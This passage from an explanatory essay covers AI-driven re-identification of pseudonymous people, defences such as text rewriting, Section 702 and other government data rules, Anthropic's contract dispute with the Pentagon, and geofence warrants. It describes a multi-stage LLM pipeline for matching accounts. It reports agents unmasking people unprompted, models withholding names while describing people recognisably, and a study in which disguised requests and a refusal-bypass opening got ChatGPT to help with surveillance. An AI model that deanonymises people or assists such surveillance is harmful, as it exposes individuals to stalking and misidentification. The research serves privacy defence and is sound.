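To get interviews with known answers, Wen and Li also had a model write 822 imitation interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They tried 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. The models also rated their confidence in the names they offered, which helps an attacker a great deal. For the six strongest combinations with web search, only 18% to 45% of all the names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the high-confidence names.

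Finding a page about the person was harder than recognizing it. Once the right name appeared in the search results, the models chose it 91% of the time. A pharmacist who appears online only in a running club's results is therefore safer than a consultant with a website. But staying out of search results does not always help, because three openly available models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using only what they had retained from training.

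### Matching accounts in bulk

An agent that searches the web for one person at a time is slow. Lermen and colleagues also built a faster system for matching two large collections of profiles. It started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, much as the recruiter starts with Ruth's name and looks for her pseudonym. It has four stages:

1. *Extract.* A language model reads each account's posts and summarizes what they reveal about the author, such as a job, a city or a hobby.
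2. *Search.* Another model turns each summary into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system shortlists the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. *Reason.* A language model compares the shortlist with the profile and picks the likeliest account or none. A stronger model then checks the choice.
4. *Calibrate.* The stronger model gives each match a confidence score, and the system discards those below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes wrong matches, but also some right ones.

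The threshold sets the balance between precision and recall, which here means the share of people the system finds.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% somewhat exaggerates the advance, because the researchers adapted the older method from Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on film ratings, which was not designed for job histories. AI's lead is smaller on film ratings. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents recovered 79.2% of identities from very sparse Netflix records, compared with 56.0% for an older method. Their agents also sometimes linked people to their identities during ordinary tasks, without being asked. A recruiter who asked only for background on an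 applicant might also get the applicant's pseudonym.

How much someone writes affects whether they can be identified more than the number of accounts searched does. At 90% precision, the system found 68% of people in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55% in the full pool of 89,000. But when Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users solely by the films they discussed in different communities, they found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

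Starting a new account doesn't break the link either. The researchers split 5,000 Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart, and mixed the later profiles with those of 5,000 other people. The system matched 67% of the pairs at 90% precision and 38% at 99%. Two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one, so these figures are likely too high for someone who carefully separates two identities.

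### When most targets have no match

In the Hacker News test, every LinkedIn profile belonged to someone with an account in the pool. The recruiter has no such assurance. Suppose the pharmacy chain checks 1,000 applicants against the pharmacists' forum, with the same 45% recall and 99% precision. If all 1,000 have accounts, the system finds 450 of them and makes about 4.5 wrong matches, or one for every 220 applicants. If fewer applicants have accounts and the wrong matches stay as frequent, the results change:

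| Applicants with an account | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 100 | 45 | 4.5 | 91% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 9% |

The tool is still useful to the recruiter when there is one account for every ten applicants. If there is only one for every hundred, half of its matches attach a stranger's posts to an applicant, and applicants the chain rejects because of those posts will never learn the reason.

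The table may be too generous. It assumes that the system makes wrong matches as often for people who have no account as for people who do. When an applicant does have one, the right account competes with the wrong ones. When she doesn't, any match at all is wrong. Lermen and colleagues allow for this in their own formula:

Precision = *π* × TPR / (*π* × TPR + *π* × FMR + (1 − *π*) × FPIR)

Here *π* is the share of targets who have a match, and TPR is recall. FMR is the share of people with an account whom the system matches wrongly, and FPIR is the share of people without an account for whom it names one. With *π* at 0.1, TPR at 0.45 and both error rates at 0.0045, the formula gives a precision of 91%, as in the table. If the system named an account for 2% of the applicants who had none, precision would fall to 71%.

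The researchers measured this second error rate on the split Reddit accounts but not on Hacker News. They added 5,000 people with no match and ran the system without its final stage. They report that it would find at least 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had one.

That result requires a far lower error rate than the test could detect. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could make only one wrong match among the 999,900 people without one. The researchers tested 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, its true rate of wrong matches could plausibly be as high as 600 in a million, which would lower precision to about 1.5%. The claim may be right, but establishing it would take a test with millions of unmatched people. The researchers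 note that these estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

Low precision limits mass screening more than it limits a stalker, who can spend a week investigating one suggested account. It also harms people who are wrongly identified. In Wen and Li's experiment, the models sometimes had the right name in their search results but gave another answer. In 82% of those cases, they named a specific wrong person.

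### A profile that starts with a name

Profiling a person often doesn't require unmasking them. Chen and colleagues' system starts with only a person's name and main affiliation, searches the web and combines the facts it finds into a profile. The first 30 subjects were computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system produced about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, in an average of 21 minutes and at a cost of less than $3. Human experts took 18 minutes and found about 15 facts, all correct.

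The AI profiles were much fuller, but about seven statements in each were wrong, and an employer reading a profile could not easily tell which ones.

Academics have unusually detailed public records, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations, who checked the results themselves. The system, using a different model, took about six minutes per person and found 68 facts on average, with 92% accuracy. Three quarters of the volunteers discovered information that someone had published without their consent. The result suggests that the method works outside universities, although the sample was small and included only people willing to let strangers profile them.

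Pseudonyms and encryption had no bearing on any of this, because the system read only public pages under the subjects' own names.

### Chatbot prompts sent through a proxy

People also reveal a great deal to chatbots. An *anonymising proxy* removes the account name and internet address from a user's prompts before passing them to an AI company, but the company still receives the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could recognise its own customers from that text.

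The researchers used two public collections of real conversations, one of general chatbot use and one of software developers' exchanges with coding agents. They treated the earlier conversations as a company's records of known customers and the latest quarter as anonymous prompts, as if everyone had switched to a proxy on the same day. They matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar earlier ones, mainly by comparing embeddings.

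With the system set to wrongly match at most 10% of the people who were not in the records, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the known developers and for up to about 10% of the known chatbot users. The test included only about 30 known developers, compared with 500 to 1,500 chatbot users. The developers were probably easier to link because they had left more conversations, and many may have kept working on the same project. A typical conversation in the general collection contained only 45 words from the user.

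A 10% rate of wrong matches is high for identifying people. If 1,000 developers use a proxy and the company already knows 100 of them, it would correctly link 50 to 75 of those 100 and wrongly link about 90 of the other 900. If the 1,000 were ordinary chatbot users, it would correctly link about ten and still wrongly link about 90. A company could use such matches to choose advertisements, where mistakes do little harm, but a prosecutor could not rely on them.

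Pham and colleagues also grouped anonymous conversations by author, much more accurately than chance, without identifying anyone. This weakens the privacy offered by Buterin's proposal to let people pay for AI without an account name. If Ruth asks about fertility drugs on Monday and the hospital's night rota on Thursday, the text alone may show that the same person asked both questions.

Two tools for rewriting prompts barely reduced the number of people the system linked. One changes a writer's style, and the other replaces names and removes habits such as emoji and catchphrases. The test was demanding, since one recognizable conversation was enough to count a person as linked, however well the rewriting disguised the rest. But the tools also left the subject of each conversation unchanged, and a prompt has to keep its subject for the chatbot to answer it.

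The sealed hardware that Google and Apple use handles this problem better than a proxy because it also hides the text, but Ruth can then use only the models those companies offer.

### Rewriting text to hide its author

Organizations that publish interviews, medical notes or chat records usually run software that masks names, dates and email addresses. This does little to stop an AI agent from identifying people. Wen and Li masked the names in 143 of their imitation interviews. At least one model had already identified the person in each interview, and after the masking, at least one model still identified 85% of the people. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and left clues in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and the number of years it took.

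*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) introduces a more thorough tool called AURA. A model with web search first looks for details in the interview that could identify the speaker, including unusual ones that no standard list would contain. AURA masks those passages and generates several replacements for each. One model then tries to infer the hidden details from each version, and another judges how much useful content remains. AURA keeps the safest version.

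The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that agents had traced to a person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They used three models as attackers.

| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| Earlier tool that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66% |
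| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Word-by-word noise, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Word-by-word noise, ε = 140 | 4 to 10 | 59% |

AURA's result is the best evidence that rewriting can work. With names masked, agents could still identify about half to three quarters of the 53 interviews. AURA cut that to at most seven and kept about three quarters of what a researcher would want from the interviews. It can also run with an openly available model, so the original interviews do not have to go to an AI company.

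The last two rows show why differential privacy, which works well for statistics, is a poor fit for prose. The noise replaces words at random, and ε applies to each word separately. Even at an ε of 10, a very weak guarantee that lets one word's likelihood ratio reach about 22,000, the text was useless. With less noise, the text became readable, but agents could again identify some of the speakers.

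### Attackers who adapt

AURA has no mathematical guarantee, and Li and colleagues warn that stronger models may find clues that their three attackers missed. The attackers received only a standard instruction and the rewritten interview. A real attacker could try several models, or take into account that someone had altered the text.

Some models already do this without instruction. In another test, Wen and Li replaced true details with plausible false ones. This was their most effective change to the text, cutting the models' average success from 75% to 34%. But several models detected that the false details clashed with the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still identified the right person. The best attacker still identified 57% of the people. False details also make an interview less useful to honest readers, who can't tell which parts are invented.

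*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most striking results for a defence, TRACE-RPS. TRACE rewrites the most revealing words, so that "a bloke in Montreal" becomes "a person in a city". RPS then adds a string of characters that makes a model likely to refuse when asked to guess facts about the writer. On small open models, the two together cut correct guesses from about 50% to below 5%.

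That figure counts every refusal as a failure. If the attacker picked an answer at random whenever the model refused, the success rate would be about 13% to 16%, since some questions have only two or three possible answers. The researchers need access to a model's internal probabilities to design the string, so rewriting was the only method they could use on commercial models. Rewriting reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to about 27%. It hides some facts better than others. For one small model, correct guesses of location fell from 74% to 7%, but those of income fell only from 51% to 41%.

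An attacker can also remove the string. Yan and colleagues tested this on two small models, using the string without the rewriting. The string had cut correct guesses to 2% or less, but when the attacker first used another model to clean the text, accuracy recovered to 24% on one and 34% on the other, compared with 54% and 57% with no defence. If the text had also been rewritten, the attacker would be left with the rewritten version, from which these models still guessed correctly about a fifth of the time. The string's effect also depends on which model the attacker uses, which someone posting on a forum can't know. Strings designed for one model often worked on related ones, but Qwen2.5 kept guessing even after it had refused, so the researchers needed a different string to steer it towards wrong answers.

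AI companies could instead tell their models not to identify people. When Wen and Li tested such an instruction, the average success rate fell from 75% to 22%, but results varied widely between models. One version of GPT-5.6 Terra stopped naming anyone, Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half the people, and Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more than before. When the models withheld a name, they had still found it in 37% of cases, and they often described the person in enough detail for a reader to identify them.

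Chen and colleagues tried a similar instruction, but it blocked almost nothing. Their system divides the work into small tasks, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, and each task looks harmless by itself. For the same reason, Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect this use. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the instruction out.

### What the tools still protect

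Every attack in these experiments began with text that a model could read. None of them shows how to read an end-to-end encrypted message or obtain a location history that never leaves the phone. Better inference doesn't weaken differential privacy either. Its limit holds against any method of analysis, including future ones, if the publisher chose a small ε and added the noise correctly. People who want to keep data out of reach are right about data that nobody else has obtained.

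However, these tools protect particular records, and the same fact may appear in others. One of Chen and colleagues' volunteers had a public account about food and cafés. The posts came from one city on working days and another at weekends, and some were about expensive restaurants. The system worked out the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and the volunteer's approximate wealth, and the volunteer confirmed all three. Switching off the phone's location history would not have hidden any of them.

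Rewriting is most useful to an organization that controls a whole collection of text before releasing it and can accept losing some detail. A university publishing interviews, for example, could run AURA, test whether several models can still identify the speakers, and withhold any interviews where they can. Ruth could use the same tools on her forum posts, but if they changed a complaint about a flooded underpass into one about travel, the post would no longer be useful to her neighbours.

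She also can't rewrite a post after others have copied it, and the models available to attackers keep improving. Before any masking, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 interviews, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified up to 95%. Text that was safe to publish in 2025 may not be safe now. For posts that are already public, the supporters of prohibition have the better argument, because only a rule about using them can still apply to every copy.

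Deletion helps in some cases. Chen and colleagues used their profiles to help volunteers request erasure of their personal data, a right under the GDPR, and got some original pages and their copies taken down. The volunteers first needed the profiles to learn which pages to ask about. A model trained before the pages disappeared may still be able to repeat their contents.

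## Do prohibitions restrain governments and AI suppliers?

A rule on how data may be used can cover every copy of Ruth Kessel's forum posts, but it protects her only if the people it binds obey it. Fines do little to deter government agencies, which often work in secret. A rule is therefore likely to restrain an agency only if someone outside the agency can discover a breach and has the power to act on it.

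Rules have stopped some large programmes. For years the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that no law authorized the collection, and in June Congress voted to end it. But the case succeeded only because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked proof of the programme in 2013. Before the leak, people whose records the agency held could not show a court that the programme affected them.

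### Searching for Americans under Section 702

Under Section 702, passed in 2008, agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a judge approving each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a *certification*, which includes procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the certification once a year. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, the government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025.

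Agencies may not target Americans, but they collect both sides of a target's conversations. If Ruth emails a former colleague in Istanbul who is a target, her message goes into the database. An FBI agent can then search for her name or email address without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. She would normally learn of the search only if prosecutors used the results against her.

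FBI staff used to break this rule often. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) refers to hundreds of thousands of improper searches. A court opinion released in 2023 described some of them, including searches for people arrested at protests in 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, tightened the procedures, and in 2024 Congress wrote many of his changes into law. For example, the FBI's deputy director must now approve searches aimed at elected officials, political candidates or the media.

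The number of searches then fell steeply:

| Year | Searches for Americans | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, says the 2024 law had "a dramatic effect". The number had already halved before that law passed, so Wray's internal rules probably account for part of the drop. The government described the 2025 rise as slight, but it was more than a third.

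These figures leave out an unknown number of searches. One FBI tool let agents pick a target's phone number or email address and then choose from a list of people who had been in contact with it. Choosing an American from the list brought up that person's messages, much as typing in a name would have, but the FBI did not log it as a search. Justice Department lawyers learned of this around August 2024. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly ruled that using such a filter to look for information on Americans counts as a search, and the administration planned to appeal.

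Gerstell thinks most of the uncounted searches would have met the standard anyway, but concedes that nobody has the data to confirm it. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology is less reassured. The 2024 law requires the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, to audit the FBI's searches, but the auditors depend on the FBI to log them all. The auditors did eventually find the gap, and the court did act on it, about nineteen months later. The new rules probably reduced searching, but nobody outside the government can say by how much.

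### Analysis without a search term

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argues that AI could make even a perfect count of searches irrelevant (Ball, 2026, *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*). Her argument depends on the statute's definition of a search, or "query," as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve Americans' communications.

1. The limits apply when an official uses a term such as Ruth's name, phone number or email address.
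2. An AI model can read everything in the database, including the messages of Americans who have been in touch with targets.
3. An official could ask the model who in the database seems to be planning a protest at a military base, without entering anything that refers to a particular American.
4. The administration could then argue that it had not searched for an American, so it needed no justification or approval and had nothing to log.

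If Ruth had told her colleague in Istanbul about such a protest, the model could identify her even though no official had ever heard of her.

Goitein predicts this legal argument but does not claim that an agency has already used it. The surveillance court's ruling on filters counts somewhat against the argument, because the court treated something other than a typed name as a search. But an agent who used the filter still chose a particular person from a list. An open-ended question to a model is further from the statute's wording, so the court could decide it differently.

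The government's case for renewing Section 702 mostly doesn't address the use of AI to read everyone's messages. The government says that the law targets only foreigners abroad, that searches for Americans have fallen, and that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations. It also says the law helped to stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. These are reasons to value the programme, and the fall in searches is a fair answer to critics of the FBI's past conduct. But a count of searches for named people doesn't measure how often a model reads everyone's messages. The warrant requirement that reformers want wouldn't cover that reading either if Congress applied it only to searches that use an American's name or other identifier.

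### Why collection continued after the law lapsed

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date to force itself to reconsider the law regularly. On 11 June 2026 the House failed to pass a short extension, and the law expired the next day. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) blames Republican leaders, who had refused to allow votes on reforms.

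The agencies kept collecting after Section 702 lapsed. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps every existing order and directive in force until its own expiry date. The surveillance court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so they last until March 2027. Companies can't use the lapse as a reason to stop complying. Yahoo refused to comply during a similar gap in 2008, and the court ordered it to. A company that refused today would face fines of at least $250,000 a day, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026).

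If Congress has not renewed the law by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Covering as many targets as in 2025 would take more than 950 applications a day, so most of the collection would presumably stop. But it might continue in another form. In June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to look for other ways to watch the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing those methods.

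Renewal of the law looked likely in early December. Ball reported on 9 December that the White House and Republican leaders wanted to include renewal in a package with the defence bill and government funding, which opponents would struggle to block. Even a six-month extension could allow collection to continue for about eighteen months, because the court could approve new year-long certifications just before the extension ran out. Reformers, who see the renewal vote as their best chance to change the law, would then have to wait for most of President Trump's remaining term.

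### Merging the government's databases

Federal agencies have traditionally kept their records in separate systems, partly for bureaucratic reasons. This made aggregation harder, because anyone who wanted to combine a person's tax, benefit and employment records had to approach several agencies. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and share unclassified records across the government. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit he had created on his first day back in office, were already gaining access to several agencies' systems.

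One of the Privacy Act's exceptions lets an agency's own staff see a person's record without consent if they need it to do their jobs. Much of the litigation was about whether DOGE's staff qualified for this exception.

The clearest ruling concerns the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, which holds records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers (Democracy Defenders Fund, *Big Win for Federal Workers*, 2026). Unions sued over DOGE's access to these records. Judge Denise Cote issued a preliminary injunction in June 2025 and ruled on 20 October 2026 that OPM had broken the law (Trujillo, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, 2026).

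That final ruling came about 21 months after Trump created DOGE, and the judge has not yet decided on a remedy. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs still want the court to order deletion of any copies DOGE's agents hold. The government argues that they need no further relief, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). Even if the court orders deletion, the workers will have to rely largely on the government's word that it has found every copy.

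In other cases, officials gained access to data before the courts had settled whether that was legal. In June 2025, in *Social Security Administration v. AFSCME*, the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued. In August 2025, the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers. In November, a federal judge found that this broke tax confidentiality law and blocked further transfers under the policy.

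One ruling applied to aggregation itself. WCBI's *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 a federal judge blocked a centralized database of Americans' private information, finding that the administration had acted unlawfully in creating it. Ruth could not have kept her own records out of the database, because she had to give them to the agencies. Privacy engineers would still call the ruling late, since the government had already built the database.

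Breaches of the Privacy Act were much easier to discover here than breaches of Section 702's search rules. Agency staff saw DOGE's people arrive and told journalists, and unions could sue on behalf of members whose records OPM plainly held. The main problem was speed, because someone with access can copy a database in hours, while the final judgment on OPM took most of two years. Technical controls inside the agencies, such as limits on who can open a file, would have helped only if the officials in charge of them had refused to grant access.

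### The British agencies' exemptions

The OPM workers in the United States had a law to rely on, but Privacy International found that British governments exempt the intelligence agencies from many of the rules they do make for AI. A separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers the agencies, and a minister can sign a certificate exempting them from much of that part on grounds of national security.

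In 2024 Parliament relaxed another set of rules, which govern the *bulk personal datasets* that British agencies hold. These are large files mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The new rules are lighter for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as material that is already public. A judicial commissioner can approve a whole category of such datasets, and an agency can then add more to it without seeking approval again. Ruth's race results, her forum posts and the voter roll might each qualify for the lighter rules, even though together they could identify her.

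British law does make it easier to complain. An independent commissioner inspects the agencies, and a special tribunal hears people who can't prove that anyone spied on them, whose cases American courts usually refuse to hear. In January 2023, in a case brought by Privacy International and another group, the tribunal publicly ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully kept people's data for years. It declined to quash the warrants under which MI5 had obtained the data, because it thought this would damage national security.

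### Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance

A company that supplies AI to a government can forbid some uses by contract, even if no law does. Anthropic has supplied its model Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

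Anthropic had almost no way to discover a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the ban as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically. The company could not directly see how the department used the model. The government's version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to build profiles of American protesters, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

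The department still wanted the ban removed. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include a clause permitting "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. In a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems.

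A Pentagon spokesman had said that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the department's definition of mass surveillance leaves out bulk purchases of brokered data, and Anthropic told it that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", in ways existing law does not address. Anthropic's ban would have been redundant only if all such surveillance were already illegal.

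The department also had reason to object even if it had no plan to spy on Americans, because generals do not want to ask a supplier's permission during a war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the military faces "operational uncertainty" if a company whose AI it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to punish a company for refusing a contract.

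Suppliers that accept Hegseth's clause leave the law as the only limit on what the department does with their models. Some of these suppliers' employees supported Anthropic in its dispute with the department. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a supporting brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

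| Date in 2026 | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for review |
| 26 March | Grants a preliminary injunction | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

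The California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The record showed that Anthropic had no hidden access to models it had already delivered, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department also kept negotiating with the company after calling it a danger.

The Washington court applied a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that the majority held a supplier can be a risk if it might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, even with good intentions. Since Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, the majority thought the department had enough reason to exclude the company. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deceptive sabotage,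 and warned that the next supplier would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Anthropic's case was still open in November. Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, because since 2018 that court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

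Winning every remaining appeal would not necessarily restore Anthropic's ban. The California judge said the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so it can buy from one with fewer conditions. Neither court was deciding whether the department may use AI to profile Americans in bulk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court, but its article *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) argues that people's privacy should not depend on the choices of private companies. The dispute supports that view, since Anthropic's ban lasted only until a powerful customer objected to it. A statute would have bound the department whichever model it bought.

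### What ChatGPT does with surveillance requests

Suppliers have more control over the services they run themselves, because they can usually read what customers ask. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently based in China, that had used ChatGPT to help build a tool for finding human-rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI discovered this breach of its rules and acted on it without a court or a regulator.

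A supplier can also train its models to refuse such requests, which avoids the need to catch anyone afterwards. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested how often ChatGPT refuses by putting 110 requests to the free public version between March and May 2026. They included requests to plan camera networks, profile individuals and infer private facts such as health or immigration status. Half were plain, and half used tricks such as a fictional setting or a false claim of authority.

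ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 disguised ones (73%). The study repeated the 22 failed plain requests with a standard opening meant to get around refusals, and eight of them succeeded. ChatGPT helped with about 70% of requests to target individuals and 69% of those to infer private facts. It helped least often with disinformation and censorship, at 44% of requests. A few answers opened with a refusal but then supplied a working program, usually a narrower or safer version of the one requested.

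These percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT helps real spies. Hussain wrote the requests to find out what kinds of help the model would give, and adjusted them after early trials, so a different set could produce quite different rates. Some requests were also close to ordinary work. For example, someone installing several face recognition cameras in a shopping centre would ask much the same questions as a secret police force. Hussain ran most requests only once, did not test whether the advice worked, and could not identify the exact version of the model.

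The study is still good evidence that refusals are an unreliable barrier, since more than half of the requests that used no trick worked. Detection may not make up for this on a free service. All of the study's requests came from logged-out sessions, so OpenAI had no account to ban.

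## Cases where a technical measure and a legal rule met the same practice

Technical barriers, unlike laws and contracts, work even if nobody is watching for breaches, but they depend on whoever runs the system. In four recent cases, engineers and lawmakers dealt with the same practice at roughly the same time, so we can compare how fast each remedy worked, whom it covered, what it missed and who could undo it.

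### Google's store of location histories

A *geofence warrant* orders a company to identify the phones near a crime scene at the time of the crime. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) records that Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that by 2021 they made up over a quarter of the American warrants Google received. Apple received only 36 in 2022.

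Police sought location records from Google because of its Location History service. Once a user switched it on, the service logged the phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres, and Google kept the log on its own servers. About 592 million accounts had the service on in 2018, and Google had to search all of them to answer a single warrant.

The Supreme Court's case began in May 2019, when a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras had filmed him apparently talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant that worked in three steps:

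1. Google listed, without names, the 19 users whose phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied those users' movements over two hours, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area right after it. The second step also exposed other people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

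The method could lead police to the wrong person. Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants* describes how Arizona police arrested Jorge Molina, a warehouse worker, for murder because a phone logged into his Google account had been near the shooting. His mother's former boyfriend had been using one of Molina's old phones. Molina spent six days in jail and lost his job.

For years, Google's legal department was the main check on geofence warrants. It objected to more than 3,000 on constitutional grounds, and the police never replied to over 2,500 of those objections. One warrant, covering 489 acres of Albuquerque, would have included more than a thousand people at a funeral. In Chatrie's case, the police first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. But Google received roughly 20,000 geofence warrants in 2019 and 2020 alone, so it objected to fewer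 than one in six overall.

In December 2023 Google announced that it would store Location History on users' phones, delete it after three months by default instead of eighteen, and encrypt any backup so that Google could not read it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had been asking for such a change for years. Google finished moving or deleting the old records in July 2025, and since then it has been unable to answer geofence warrants for this data, even when the police have good reasons for seeking it.

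Google's decision to keep location histories on users' phones applied worldwide, including to people who had never heard of geofence warrants. It did not cover other location data that Google collects, and police can still seek a warrant for a known suspect's records. Google could also reverse the change, since no law requires it to keep the histories on phones.

### What the Supreme Court decided

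On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that the police carried out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Police therefore generally need a valid warrant for such data.

It argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. *Carpenter*, the 2018 decision on phone companies' records, had concerned seven days of data and had not decided whether shorter periods count. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer. Police can also choose a place, such as a gun show or a political rally, and see who was there. A time limit would do little to restrain them, because they could pick any two hours from a complete record.

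The government also relied on the *third-party doctrine*, under which people lose their Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court developed it in the 1970s, in cases about cheques held by a bank and numbers dialled on a telephone. Chatrie had switched Location History on, so the government argued that he had accepted the risk that Google would pass his data on. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted people to switch it on, and had warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. Almost everything people do on a phone, including sending an email, requires agreeing to something. She concluded that people don't surrender their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

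Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for a different reason. He considered the location history Chatrie's property, even though Google stored it, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it.

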